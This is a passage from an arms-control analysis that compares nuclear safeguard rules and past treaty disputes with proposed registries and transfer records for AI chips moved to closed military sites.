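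Rockwood is less sure. She cites a 1978 letter in which the Director General assured Australia that the agency must report any arrangement to the Board, which would then take "the appropriate action". She concludes that an arrangement for submarine fuel would need the Board's approval. The question was still open in 2025, when no state had yet used the procedure. That year the IAEA circulated a communication that criticized AUKUS, the partnership under which Australia is to acquire nuclear submarines, and called for all member states to take part equally in deciding how to apply the provision.

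The provision's scope is also disputed. According to an opinion article in InDepthNews, the provision is usually interpreted as covering ships, submarines, military space vehicles and reactors for military bases, but neither the Board nor any NPT review conference has tested a definition.

An AI agreement could avoid much of this dispute by listing the closed sites and fixing a ceiling on the book stock. Any transfer could then go ahead automatically once inspectors had identified the chips, provided that the book stock stayed below the ceiling. Rivals could not veto individual shipments, and few militaries would tolerate such a veto anyway. The governments would argue about the ceiling only once, when they negotiated it.

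Brazil and Argentina negotiated different wording with the IAEA in 1991. They accepted safeguards on material in "all nuclear activities", not only peaceful ones, so submarine fuel formally stays under the agreement and is subject to "special procedures". Rockwood stresses that Brazil can't remove material from the agency's oversight merely by giving it a military purpose, and must first conclude an arrangement with the agency. Similar wording might suit chips better than "non-application" because it would make clear that the other parties still have an interest in the closed stock.

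### What nuclear-weapon states accept

The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have volunteered to open some civilian sites under voluntary-offer agreements. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2018) contains the British version. According to its preamble, Britain wanted to show other countries that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

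Britain accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its facilities "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". It gives the IAEA a list of facilities and may remove any facility from the list for such reasons at any time. It may also withdraw material from a listed facility. Britain must give advance notice in both cases, but the agreement sets no minimum period. For exports, the agreement normally requires ten days' notice. Britain does not have to explain the military purpose or make an arrangement with the agency first. If it later decides that the material no longer needs to be secret, it reports the return as an ordinary inventory change.

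For chips, the equivalent of a withdrawal is a declared transfer, and the equivalent of a deletion from the list is the redesignation of a whole site. The IAEA should learn what material is withdrawn, because the British reporting rules also cover shipments to activities outside safeguards. However, the agreement has no running total like the one in paragraph 14. The IAEA could add up the withdrawals, but it would have no opening balance for the military stock and no figures for material that had never been at a listed site.

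The agency chooses which listed facilities it will inspect routinely, and the others only have to supply information. If Britain deleted one of these others from the list, the last figure for its contents might come from the operator alone. An AI agreement could require a full count of a site's chips before any redesignation.

The British text contains an unusual safeguard for material covered by older agreements. Britain and the IAEA suspend inspections under those agreements, but the material under the new agreement must always be at least equal in amount and composition to what the older ones would have covered. Under a similar rule for chips, a state that had imported 50,000 H100s under a promise of inspection could move some of them to a closed site if it put the same number of other H100s under inspection.

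Rockwood finds that all five voluntary agreements let the state withdraw material at its own discretion, and none has a counterpart to paragraph 14. The American offer excludes only facilities with direct national security significance, while China offers only what it chooses to designate. The United States and China would be the most important parties to an agreement on AI chips, and both may well prefer terms like those they already have. Under such terms, each would notify the other of transfers, with no limit on how much its closed stock could grow.

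### The rules applied to chips

| What happens to the chip | Nearest nuclear rule | Effect on the accounts | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | Paragraph 11 | Termination once the agency confirms it | Good, if inspectors can identify the remains |
| Obsolete | Paragraph 11 | Termination only if it has no relevant use | Poor, because old chips still work |
| Exported | Paragraph 12 | The recipient state takes responsibility | Good, if the recipient confirms arrival |
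| Built into other equipment | Paragraphs 13, 35 and 36 | Termination if nobody can recover it, otherwise exemption | Depends on how easily someone can remove it |
| Kept in a small laboratory | Paragraph 37 | Exemption up to a national limit | Good, if the limit is low |
| Moved to a closed military site | Paragraph 14 | Inspection stops, but the state keeps reporting the total | Closest match, but without a ceiling |
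| Inside a site that the state closes | British Article 1 | The site leaves the list after advance notice | Weak, with no running total |

Termination is the wrong rule for a chip that goes to a closed site, because the chip works as well there as it did before. If safeguards had terminated on the 60,000 H100-equivalents that moved into closed sites in the earlier example, the accounts would treat them like shredded chips, and there would be no total to compare with the ceiling. Under a rule like paragraph 14, they would stay in the accounts until they came back or inspectors confirmed their destruction.

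Paragraph 14 sets no maximum. A state may withdraw as much material as its permitted military activity uses, and the agency can't refuse a withdrawal for being too large. Of these provisions, only paragraph 37 limits a state's unsafeguarded stocks, and its limits are small. A rule for chips could combine the running total from paragraph 14, the phrase "may not at any time exceed" from paragraph 37, and the advance notice, checks and seals from the export rules.

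### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Chips should be easier to account for than submarine fuel when they return. A reactor uses up some of the uranium in its fuel and creates plutonium, so the fuel that comes out differs from what went in. To calculate what should be left, the agency would need to know how much energy the reactor had produced, which a navy may well keep secret. A GPU comes back as the same model with the same serial number, unless someone has tampered with it.

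Serial numbers also let inspectors detect false returns. Suppose a state secretly delivers 5,000 new H100s to a closed site and later sends them out as "returns". If the accounts record only quantities, the site's recorded stock falls by 5,000 although none of the declared chips has left. With serial numbers, inspectors will see that the returned chips were never recorded as going in. The reporting duty in paragraph 14 covers only quantity and composition, so a chip agreement would have to require serial numbers as well.

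Chips are also easier to account for at the start of the supply chain, because inspectors would have only a small number of factories to cover. Uranium mines and processing plants are spread much more widely than chip production, as Baker notes, and INFCIRC/153 excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards. As a result, he writes, the agency can't assume that it has accounted for all the uranium a country has mined, so it can't rely on subtraction to find what is missing.

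Centrifuges that produce weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, which may expose undeclared work. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A data center gives off heat and draws a lot of power, but neither would show whether a closed building held 100,000 chips or 130,000 that were used less heavily.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so if a state hid enough for a bomb in 1975, it still has enough for a bomb. But chips lose much of their relative value within a few years. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, has about 14 percent of the rated speed of the B200, announced in 2024. If a state left 50,000 A100s out of its opening balance, it would gain 15,750 H100-equivalents. The same number of B200s would add 113,750, more than the whole ceiling in the example. Old omissions therefore matter less as newer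 chips arrive, though better algorithms offset some of the older chips' decline in relative value.

Checking material when it returns to inspection would be less useful for chips, however, because they age quickly. Some submarine reactors run for more than 30 years on one load of fuel, and the uranium is still worth measuring when it comes out. By the time a military releases its worn-out chips, they have already done most of the computing that worried other states. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a false entry when the chips move into the military stock.

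The largest difference is how much work the military must do to misuse the stock while it is out of inspection. To make a bomb from submarine fuel, a state has to take the fuel out of the reactor or divert it beforehand, then process it and build the weapon. The operators of a closed data center can switch from translating intercepted messages to training a forbidden model in an afternoon, without any such conversion. The drafters of paragraph 14 could leave the amount open because the NPT was not meant to prevent submarines. In an agreement on AI, the computing at closed sites may be what the other side fears, and a promise about its use would be impossible to check from outside.

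## What past treaties show about stocks outside inspection

Four past cases come closest to the problem of closed chip stocks: British withdrawals of nuclear material from safeguards, the talks over fuel for Australian and Brazilian submarines, the US government's accounts of its own plutonium, and a treaty on conventional weapons in Europe. In each, governments kept, or tried to agree on, accounts of material or weapons that other states could not fully inspect. None combined a closed stock, a reported inflow and a ceiling, so none tests the whole arrangement. Four cases are also too few to show how often states cheat, and they aren't a fair sample. Much of the British and American evidence exists only because those governments chose to publish it, which a government with something to hide would be less likely to do.

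### British withdrawals from safeguards

Britain made its first voluntary agreement with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in 1978. Article 14 allowed withdrawals for national security reasons, as the 2018 successor agreement does. But the government normally had to give both agencies ten days' notice, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989).

For years, only the inspectors saw these notices. In 1989 a minister admitted that some withdrawals were permanent but said that revealing the details would not be in the public interest, according to Hansard. The government was still refusing in 1990, when it told Parliament that the agencies received the information "on a strictly confidential basis", according to Hansard (1990). Under a chip agreement, a state could likewise report its transfers to an inspectorate in confidence, and the inspectorate would tell other governments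 only whether the total was below the ceiling. Rivals would learn less about each other's military computing, but they would have to trust the inspectorate's total.

Ministers gave fuller answers in the 1990s. Britain sent 571 notices between May 1979 and January 1994, according to Hansard's *Safeguards Agreement*. Most covered material that went to defence ministry sites for processing and then came back, or minor items such as depleted uranium for radiation shielding. Seventy involved plutonium, and a minister described these in Hansard (1994) as either small samples or parts of exchanges with no net transfer out of safeguards.

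A net transfer of zero means that as much plutonium came back as went out, but not necessarily the same plutonium. Nothing in the answers suggests that Britain used such exchanges to get better material. But with chips, a net figure could hide an exchange of old models for new ones. Moving 5,000 B200s into the military stock and taking 5,000 A100s out would add 9,800 H100-equivalents to it, nearly all the room left under the ceiling in the earlier example.

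The government changed its policy in 1998, after a defence review. It had sent 591 notices by then, and it promised to limit future withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for explosives and to publish information about them, Hansard (1998) shows. Two years later, it gave Parliament a paper that listed past withdrawals by year, material and quantity, according to Hansard (2000). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, now publishes a table every year, such as ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025*. Together with ONR's tables for 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it gives these figures:

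| Year | Notices for depleted uranium | Depleted uranium (kg) | Other withdrawals include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 34 | 555.8 | Milligrams of highly enriched uranium |
| 2022 | 24 | 454.3 | 43.85 g of plutonium |
| 2023 | 29 | 472.5 | Milligrams of plutonium |
| 2024 | 33 | 586 | Milligrams of plutonium |
| 2025 | 26 | 408 | 5 g of uranium |

The depleted uranium is shielding in containers that workers use when they replace old radioactive sources at defence sites. ONR describes these withdrawals as temporary, but the tables do not list the returns. The withdrawals over the five years add up to almost 2.5 tonnes, but only a few containers may have been outside safeguards at any one time, and some may have been withdrawn several times. Adding up chip transfers from a log that omits returns would similarly overstate the closed stock.

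The plutonium withdrawn in 2022 went to analysis or research, according to ONR, and weighed less than 1/180 of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb.

Outsiders can check a declared flow only at the inspected end. The IAEA had the right to verify material at the facilities it selected for inspection, so it could compare a notice with what was missing there and examine any material that came back. It could not follow the material into a defence site or confirm how it was used there.

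The British record gives no reason to doubt the notices, but recent withdrawals have been so small and harmless that Britain would gain little by falsifying them. The notices are therefore little evidence of whether a state would report honestly if it were moving 60,000 H100-equivalents into military service.

Some British civil material was also outside inspection because of its location. Aldermaston, where Britain makes the nuclear components of its warheads, also used to produce fuel for civil research reactors. After 1973, Euratom did not safeguard this material because the government needed to protect secrets at the site, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*. Between 1961 and 1984, Aldermaston sent fuel containing 2.82 tonnes of plutonium to one civil site, Winfrith. Chips that do civilian work inside a closed military site would be just as hard to inspect,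 which is another reason to count chips by location.

### Submarine fuel for Australia and Brazil

Australia is negotiating how its submarine fuel will leave normal safeguards under Article 14 of its IAEA agreement, which corresponds to paragraph 14 of the model text. It has not yet received any of the fuel. According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, the AUKUS naval propulsion agreement, in force since January 2025, allows Britain and the United States to transfer nuclear material to Australia only after the Article 14 arrangement is in place.

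The negotiations have been slow. The IAEA's Director General reported on the programme in September 2022, June 2023 and November 2024, according to a joint statement in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna). He had delivered a fourth report by March 2026, when the three governments addressed the agency's board (Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, 2026). In June 2026, almost four years after the first report, the two sides were still discussing how to structure the material balance area, a basic part of the accounts, according to a statement from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna.

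Brazil is developing its submarine largely by itself. It is in talks with the IAEA and ABACC about the "special procedures" in its agreement. ABACC is the agency through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear material. In another statement to the board, Australia welcomed Brazil's cooperation with the two agencies but gave no terms for the procedures.

Australia's suppliers can withhold the fuel until Australia has an arrangement with the IAEA, but Brazil enriches uranium itself. Similarly, a foreign supplier could refuse to deliver chips to a country that had not yet agreed on rules for its closed sites, but nobody outside could impose that condition on a state that makes its own chips.

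The technical dispute is about how inspectors could follow the fuel without learning how the reactor works. Navies keep the composition and arrangement of their fuel secret because these can reveal a reactor's power and endurance. The AUKUS governments plan to give Australia complete, welded reactor units. Inspectors could treat each unit as a single item. They could record its identity and seal it before it went into the submarine, then check the identity and seal when it came out, perhaps decades later.

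An intact seal would show that nobody had opened the unit, but not how much uranium it originally held. To verify the amount, inspectors would need either measurements, which might reveal something about the design, or a supplier's figure they could trust. The IAEA (2024) said it was discussing possible monitoring and verification activities with Australia, as well as voluntary transparency measures. How much inspectors can learn will depend on which of these become part of the arrangement rather than remaining voluntary.

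In *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, Rauf (2026) argues that Australia, Brazil and now South Korea will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards. He expects the three countries' submarine programmes to involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it enriched to 93 percent or more. Every thousand kilograms at that enrichment contains 37 times the amount of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. Australia rejects such criticism and complained of "unfounded allegations" at the IAEA's board in 2026, according to its Permanent Mission in Vienna.

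No submarine fuel has yet gone through the procedure and come back, so neither side can point to experience, and the two negotiations can't show whether such tracking works. They do show how long the parties may need to agree on it. The first agreement is also likely to influence later ones. InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for any other country without nuclear weapons that wants nuclear-powered submarines.

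Most chips would not cause this dispute. Many companies own H100s, for example, so an inspector who reads the serial number of one learns nothing secret about its design. A chip designed specially for the military could cause it, because a state might refuse to let foreigners examine the chip closely enough to work out how many H100-equivalents it represents. The parties would then have to accept a declared figure or agree on a deliberately high one.

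### The plutonium that the United States could not find

The British and Australian cases concern material that moves after the rules are in place. But a closed stock may already be decades old when accounting begins, and even its owner may not know its exact size.

The US government has tried to account for all the plutonium it has owned since 1944. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) gives these figures, with some of the smaller entries combined here:

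| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Production | 103.4 |
| Research reactors, foreign countries and US industry | +8.3 |
| **Total acquired** | **111.7** |
| Wartime use and tests | −3.4 |
| Waste | −7.8 |
| Decay, use in reactors and transfers to others | −2.8 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| **Expected stock** | **97.8** |
| **Stock held in September 2009** | **95.4** |
| **Missing from the accounts** | **2.4** |

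The missing 2.4 tonnes equal 300 times the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold, or roughly 300 bombs' worth of plutonium, but this does not mean that someone stole it. The department mainly blames its early records and instruments, especially those from before 1970, and thinks that much of the missing material went into waste without anyone recording the full amount.

Good evidence supports one part of that explanation. Between 1954 and 1970, the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado sent waste to Idaho for burial. The original records listed 332.5 kilograms of plutonium in it, but a later study estimated 1,101.2 kilograms, more than three times as much. Workers in those years could not measure the contents of waste containers well. If the department corrected the accounts, the gap would shrink by about 0.77 tonnes. Another 1.1 tonnes are missing from the accounts for Hanford, the main early production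 site, where estimates of the plutonium in waste are still changing.

The gap was 2.8 tonnes in the department's first balance, published in 1996. It shrank after workers recovered 0.3 tonnes while emptying and closing Rocky Flats, and another 0.1 tonnes at Hanford. They had to take buildings apart to find some of this material.

Waste is also hard to estimate afterwards. The department put the plutonium in its waste at 9.7 tonnes in 2009, after estimating 3.9 tonnes for 1994. More than three-quarters of the increase came from new discards, and most of the rest from corrections to older figures. *Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Alvarez, 2010) used data on the waste to estimate about 12.7 tonnes. The two estimates differ by 3 tonnes, which is more than the whole gap in the plutonium balance that errors in the waste estimate might explain. If the higher estimate is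 right, the waste holds 4.9 tonnes more than the balance records as discarded, so some other entry, perhaps production, must be wrong as well.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The department publishes totals, but it reports 67.7 of the 95.4 tonnes as one combined figure for the weapons stockpile and the Pantex plant, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. It also combines classified transactions and rounding errors in a single line.

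Britain, by contrast, found more plutonium than its records could explain. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes by March 1999 and sent out 13.61 tonnes, which should have left 3.22 tonnes. The actual stock was 3.51 tonnes. The extra 0.29 tonnes was only 1.7 percent of the plutonium Aldermaston had acquired, but 9 percent of the stock expected from its records.

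When a treaty sets a ceiling, a stock larger than the records show is more worrying than a smaller one. If a treaty had limited the stock at Aldermaston to 3.4 tonnes, outsiders who had seen every record but could not enter the site would have concluded that Britain was within the limit when it was actually over. The ministry knew the true figure because it could count what was there.

The original transfer documents from Sellafield, the main source of the plutonium, might have explained the discrepancy, but for the early years only the annual accounts survive. Aldermaston also received 0.37 tonnes, more than the whole discrepancy, from sites that the records do not identify. The government concluded in the Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* that no state with a nuclear weapons programme could ever account for all its material without possible error.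 It still considered the exercise useful, both as a sign of good faith and as a way to show that a declared stock was consistent with past production.

An honest state can therefore declare a wrong opening balance, and outsiders without access to its sites cannot tell an honest mistake from a hidden reserve. In the earlier example, a gap in the chip supply figure proportionally as large as the American one would be about 21,500 H100-equivalents, more than twice the slack under the ceiling.

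Two plutonium programmes are too few to predict how large such a gap would be for chips. The chips that matter can be counted individually and are only a few years old, so their opening balance should be easier to establish if the purchase records survive. But much of the American gap probably comes from poor records of what the plants threw away, and poor records of discarded chips could leave a similar gap.

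### Soviet tanks and the conventional forces treaty

In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Some equipment did not count towards these limits, such as weapons still in manufacture, museum pieces, items awaiting export and certain vehicles of internal security forces. The treaty also excluded naval forces, at the insistence of the United States.

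Parties to the CFE Treaty exchanged detailed data on their equipment and its locations, and the number of inspections depended on those data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate document. The Federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that a state could refuse a "challenge" inspection but not an inspection of a declared site within the agreed quota. Inspectors had these rights only inside the treaty's area, so equipment east of the Urals was in effect a closed stock.

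Before signing, the Soviet Union used that boundary by moving large quantities of weapons into its Asian territory, including nearly 17,000 tanks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (1990). The treaty could not forbid this because it was not yet in force. Because of the transfer, the Soviet Union and its allies would have to destroy only about half of the 100,000 weapons that American officials had once expected.

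A state could do the same with chips by moving them to closed military sites during negotiations. If it declared them honestly, they would appear in the opening balance, and a fixed ceiling would still apply to them. But if the ceiling were based on what each side held at signature, the state would gain a higher limit by moving its chips early. The parties could avoid this by basing the ceiling on holdings at an earlier date, if they had reliable records from then.

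The treaty nearly collapsed over equipment that the Soviet Union had kept in the area. Soviet data at signature showed that 6,289 items now belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and rocket forces, according to an official US history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Moscow claimed that these items did not count. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that some had come from three army divisions, which the Soviet Union had reassigned along with their weapons.

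Outsiders disagreed about how much equipment was undeclared. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* puts the total at about 5,500 items, of which 3,738 belonged to naval infantry and coastal defence. Outsiders also disagreed about the motive. Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that it was mostly "plain old chiseling", but other US officials thought that the Soviet military wanted to press Washington to accept limits on navies.

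James Woolsey, the American ambassador to the talks, told Soviet defence minister Dmitry Yazov that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body!" The Federation of American Scientists' *Over my dead body!* reports that the Soviet Union presented new data in February 1991 that still left out the reassigned equipment. The United States and many other signatories suspended ratification.

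They reached a settlement on June 14, 1991. In its legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the Soviet Union accepted that land-based equipment of the types the treaty limited counted "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or the accompanying declarations specified otherwise. The other 21 signatories responded with matching statements, which together formed a separate international agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

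The Soviet Union also pledged to destroy at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, or convert them to civilian use, according to its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The 6,000 tanks equalled only about a third of the number it had reportedly moved east. The work took longer than planned. In 1996, Russia had to agree again to honour the pledge, which was not part of the treaty, the Jamestown Foundation reported.

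The Soviet Union also relabeled individual vehicles. By its own account, it had converted 8,900 armoured personnel carriers into what another Senate document from the Federation of American Scientists calls "look-alikes", vehicles that resembled the limited type but no longer counted as part of it. A state could try something similar with chips, for example by slowing a powerful processor with software and declaring it below the treaty's threshold. If the military could later remove the restriction inside a closed site, the chip should count at its full power.

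The reassigned divisions show that a state can shrink a counted stock without moving anything, so a guard at the gate would not have noticed the change. The 1991 settlement dealt with this by making location determine what counted. Under the same rule for chips, a state could still relabel them in place by redesignating a whole site, which makes a full count beforehand more important.

The United States and its allies had two advantages in 1991. The reassigned equipment was still in an area where the treaty provided for inspections, so they could verify it once it was counted again. They also had strong leverage because they had not yet ratified the treaty. If a state redesignated a data center years after an AI agreement took effect, inspectors would lose access the same day, and the other parties might have no leverage except the threat of leaving the agreement. It's impossible to tell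 whether that threat would be enough from one dispute with a Soviet government that wanted the treaty and collapsed within months of the settlement.

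## Proposed chip registries and supply-chain declarations

Poor early records left gaps in the American plutonium accounts. AI chips are new enough for states to avoid such gaps if someone records each chip from the day it is made. Several researchers have proposed registers that would do this, but they designed them for agreements under which inspectors can check every large data center. The designs need changes to work for military sites that stay closed.

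### What the designs would record

The simplest version comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Data center operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and would update the entry after a sale. Inspectors would then visit and ask to see a random sample. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to develop. Starting it would be hard because millions of AI chips already exist and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. New chips would be easier to register because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart list several earlier proposals, including Baker's and one by Yonadav Shavit. Baker took his method of checking serial numbers at random from Shavit's 2023 work on monitoring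 AI training.

Scher and Thiergart also consider chips that report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time a chip takes to answer shows roughly how far away it is. They expect a secure version to take at least two years. A state that extracted a chip's secret key could make another chip answer in its place. Few armed forces would let thousands of devices inside a closed military site send signals to foreign servers.

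Baker and colleagues propose accounting for computing as well as chips. Operators would declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and inspectors would check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the clusters could have done. A registry of individual chips is optional in this scheme, although it makes checking easier. Outsiders can't check the declared work at a closed site, so accounting there would rely entirely on the ownership record, which would need to list every chip.

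The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Clusters with more memory than 16 H100s would also count, so a state could not avoid the rule by using slow chips with a lot of memory. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers "where available". States would update it at least every 90 days.

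Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 chips partly because so few would take years to reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, and partly because few private individuals own that many. A lower threshold would also be hard to enforce. They think authorities could probably find a data center with 10,000 chips easily, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. Groups of chips below the threshold would stay off the register, though governments would have to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone combines them.

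A state would have to announce any transfer of AI chips, even within its own borders, at least 14 days ahead. An international technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. The body could also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage. In an emergency, the state could move chips first and report the transfer as soon as practicable. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. This is stricter than the automatic yearly write-off considered earlier.

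### Following one chip from the factory

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chip production from the factory onward, including memory, testing, packaging and server assembly, until the chips reach a declared cluster. If monitors could not track a factory's output, production there would have to stop. Scher and colleagues do not specify who should declare what at each step.

An Nvidia AI chip begins as one of several dozen identical pieces on a silicon wafer at TSMC. TSMC could declare how many wafers it finished and how many pieces on them worked. Nvidia's orders and payments, along with the sales records of companies that supply blank wafers, would confirm the number of wafers. The number of working pieces is much harder to confirm. Suppose a factory finishes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 pieces each. If 70 percent of the pieces work but the factory reports 60 percent, it can hide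 60,000 chips while reporting the correct number of wafers.

Inspectors would detect this lie at the next stage, the packaging plant, where each H100 gets five working stacks of memory. The 360,000 chips the factory admits to would need 1.8 million stacks, but the 420,000 it really made would need 2.1 million. The memory makers' delivery records would show the extra 300,000. The packaging plant might claim that it had damaged them, so inspectors would want to see the damaged packages.

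After packaging, a testing company finds out which chips work and at what speed. This is a good point to give each chip its permanent registry entry, with a serial number and a model. The model has to come from the test results because Nvidia has sold the same silicon under several names and at different speeds. The number of packages the plant sent for testing should equal the number that passed plus the number that failed, and someone would have to account for the failures too.

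An assembly company then builds the chips into servers. It could declare the serial numbers of the eight chips in each server, and Nvidia's shipping records would confirm that it had received them. When a server is sold, the seller would name the buyer and the buyer would confirm delivery. If the server crosses a border, customs officers on both sides would have their own records. The data center operator would then declare the installation, which inspectors could check on site.

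Each handover of a chip would produce two records, one from the sender and one from the recipient. A server that an assembler has shipped but no buyer has acknowledged would appear as an open entry. A secret delivery to a military site would most likely appear the same way. Many open entries would be late paperwork, but inspectors could start their inquiries with those still open after a set deadline.

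Two matching records are much weaker evidence if the same government can tell both companies what to write. The H100's supply chain runs through several countries, which gives some protection against this. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC probably makes most AI chips at two or three plants, two or three companies dominate memory production, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan could not simply sign a chip treaty, but it already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

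China is building its own chip supply chain. If one government controlled the wafer factory, the memory maker, the packaging plant and the buyer, their records could all agree and still be false. The best independent evidence would then come from foreign suppliers of machines and materials, but it would show only what the factories could have made. Narrowing down what they actually made would require inspectors in the factories.

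### Baker's routes to an undeclared location

Baker describes in an annex how inspectors could verify chip accounts using methods that nuclear inspectors already know. He aims to show that this is possible, not to recommend a policy. He assumes that states have accepted three duties. They must ensure that every advanced AI chip has certain design features, including a unique identifier. They must give an international organisation up-to-date information on the existence, location, specifications and identifiers of these chips and of the machines that make them. They must also keep data-center-capable chips in factories, data centers, warehouses or destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time.

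He then asks how a state could get chips to a place it has not declared, and proposes checks for each route:

| Route | Checks |
|---|---|
| A known factory makes more chips than it reports | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, checks on everything that leaves |
| A known factory has undeclared machines | Searches, comparison of the building with its declared layout, purchase records, checks at the gate |
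| A state builds a secret factory | Satellites, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious places |
| Someone removes chips from a data center or warehouse | Random checks of serial numbers, cameras |
| Chips disappear on the road | Cameras for the whole journey, serial number checks at data centers and warehouses |
| A plant falsely claims to have destroyed chips | Inspectors who watch, unattended surveillance equipment, or storage until the chips are obsolete |

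If these measures fail, inspectors might still find the chips in data centers. Satellite images or purchases of cooling equipment might reveal a secret data center. In a declared one, a state could hide chips among other servers, in an office or in a secret room, or move them between rooms ahead of the inspectors. Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in server rooms, search the other rooms, compare the building with its plans and watch the exits.

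He counts at least five layers of defence against a large hidden stock: two or more on each route, two or more at the destination, and information from people who know about the violation. He tentatively considers the system highly reliable, mainly because similar methods have worked well for nuclear weapons and materials.

Inspectors may know exactly where a closed military site is, but they can't count its servers or search its rooms, so only three of the five layers remain. Checks on chips in transit also become weaker, because inspectors can read serial numbers only at the inspected end of the trip. Factory checks are unaffected, so an agreement that allows closed sites would have to rely on them more than Baker does.

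The nuclear record is less reassuring here than it is for his full system. By his account, no state has tried to divert a significant amount of material from a facility under modern IAEA safeguards, but inspectors with limited access repeatedly missed secret facilities. Even with broader access, the IAEA often can't reach a firm conclusion quickly. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states that had accepted its stronger inspection rules.

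### No design allows a closed stock

None of the four designs provides for a military stock that inspectors may not examine. Baker's list of permitted places includes data centers and could include a military one, but he assumes that inspectors can enter. Baker and colleagues include limits on military AI among the rules their methods might verify, and they would protect secrets with special hardware rather than by excluding sites.

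Scher and Thiergart consider leaving some data centers out of monitoring, but only those with no AI chips or too few for a large training run. Operators would report what they have, and inspectors would confirm it. A closed military site, by contrast, may be large, and inspectors cannot confirm what is inside.

Scher and colleagues come closest to addressing closed military stocks. They acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers. Their draft treaty therefore allows different methods for sensitive sites, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security during visits. But inspectors must still be able to confirm that the chips are not doing forbidden work. If they can't, the operator must switch the chips off and let someone verify that they stay off.

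### A record for transfers to a closed site

If the parties still agreed to allow closed sites, they could build a transfer record from parts of these designs and the nuclear rules. The example below applies those sources to a case they did not cover, and its figures are invented.

| Entry | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | 800 serial numbers of B200 chips in 100 numbered servers | Baker's duty to report unique identifiers |
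| Capacity | 800 × 2.275 = 1,820 H100-equivalents | An agreed conversion table |
| Releasing site | A commercial data center on the register | The register of Scher and colleagues |
| Dates | Notice on March 1, departure on March 15, arrival by March 17 | 14 days' notice, and Baker's time limit on transit |
| Receiving account | The state's account for all its closed sites | New |
| Running total | 100,000 before and 101,820 after, under a ceiling of 110,000 | Paragraphs 14 and 37 of the IAEA's model agreement |

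Serial numbers would have to be compulsory for chips that move into closed military stocks, because once a chip without a number has entered a closed site, nobody outside can tell it from another of the same model. Scher and colleagues can accept a register that lists serial numbers only "where available" because, under their treaty, someone can always go back and look at the chips.

Inspectors must always be able to enter the releasing site. This rules out deliveries straight from a factory, unless inspectors work there and can check the chips. When a state redesignates a whole data center, it would file the same record for every chip inside after a full count.

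A single national account for chips received by closed military sites would reveal less than one account for each site. The military could move chips between these sites without telling anyone, and rivals would not learn which site was growing. Inspectors would lose little, since they can't count the chips at any of these sites, but they would have to compare the combined stock of all closed sites with the ceiling.

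Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, transfers within or between member states are presumed approved, but the United States and China could each veto a decision by the technical body. That veto would not suit closed sites, where approval should be automatic unless the total would exceed the ceiling. In that case, the state would have to bring other chips out first.

To return chips, the military would bring them to an inspected site, where inspectors would check their serial numbers against the record of what went in. The total for the closed stock would fall only after this check. The state would have to explain any chip with no record of entry. The military would have to return broken chips in the same way. When a supplier replaces a faulty chip under warranty, the old one would count as a return and the new one as a separate transfer.

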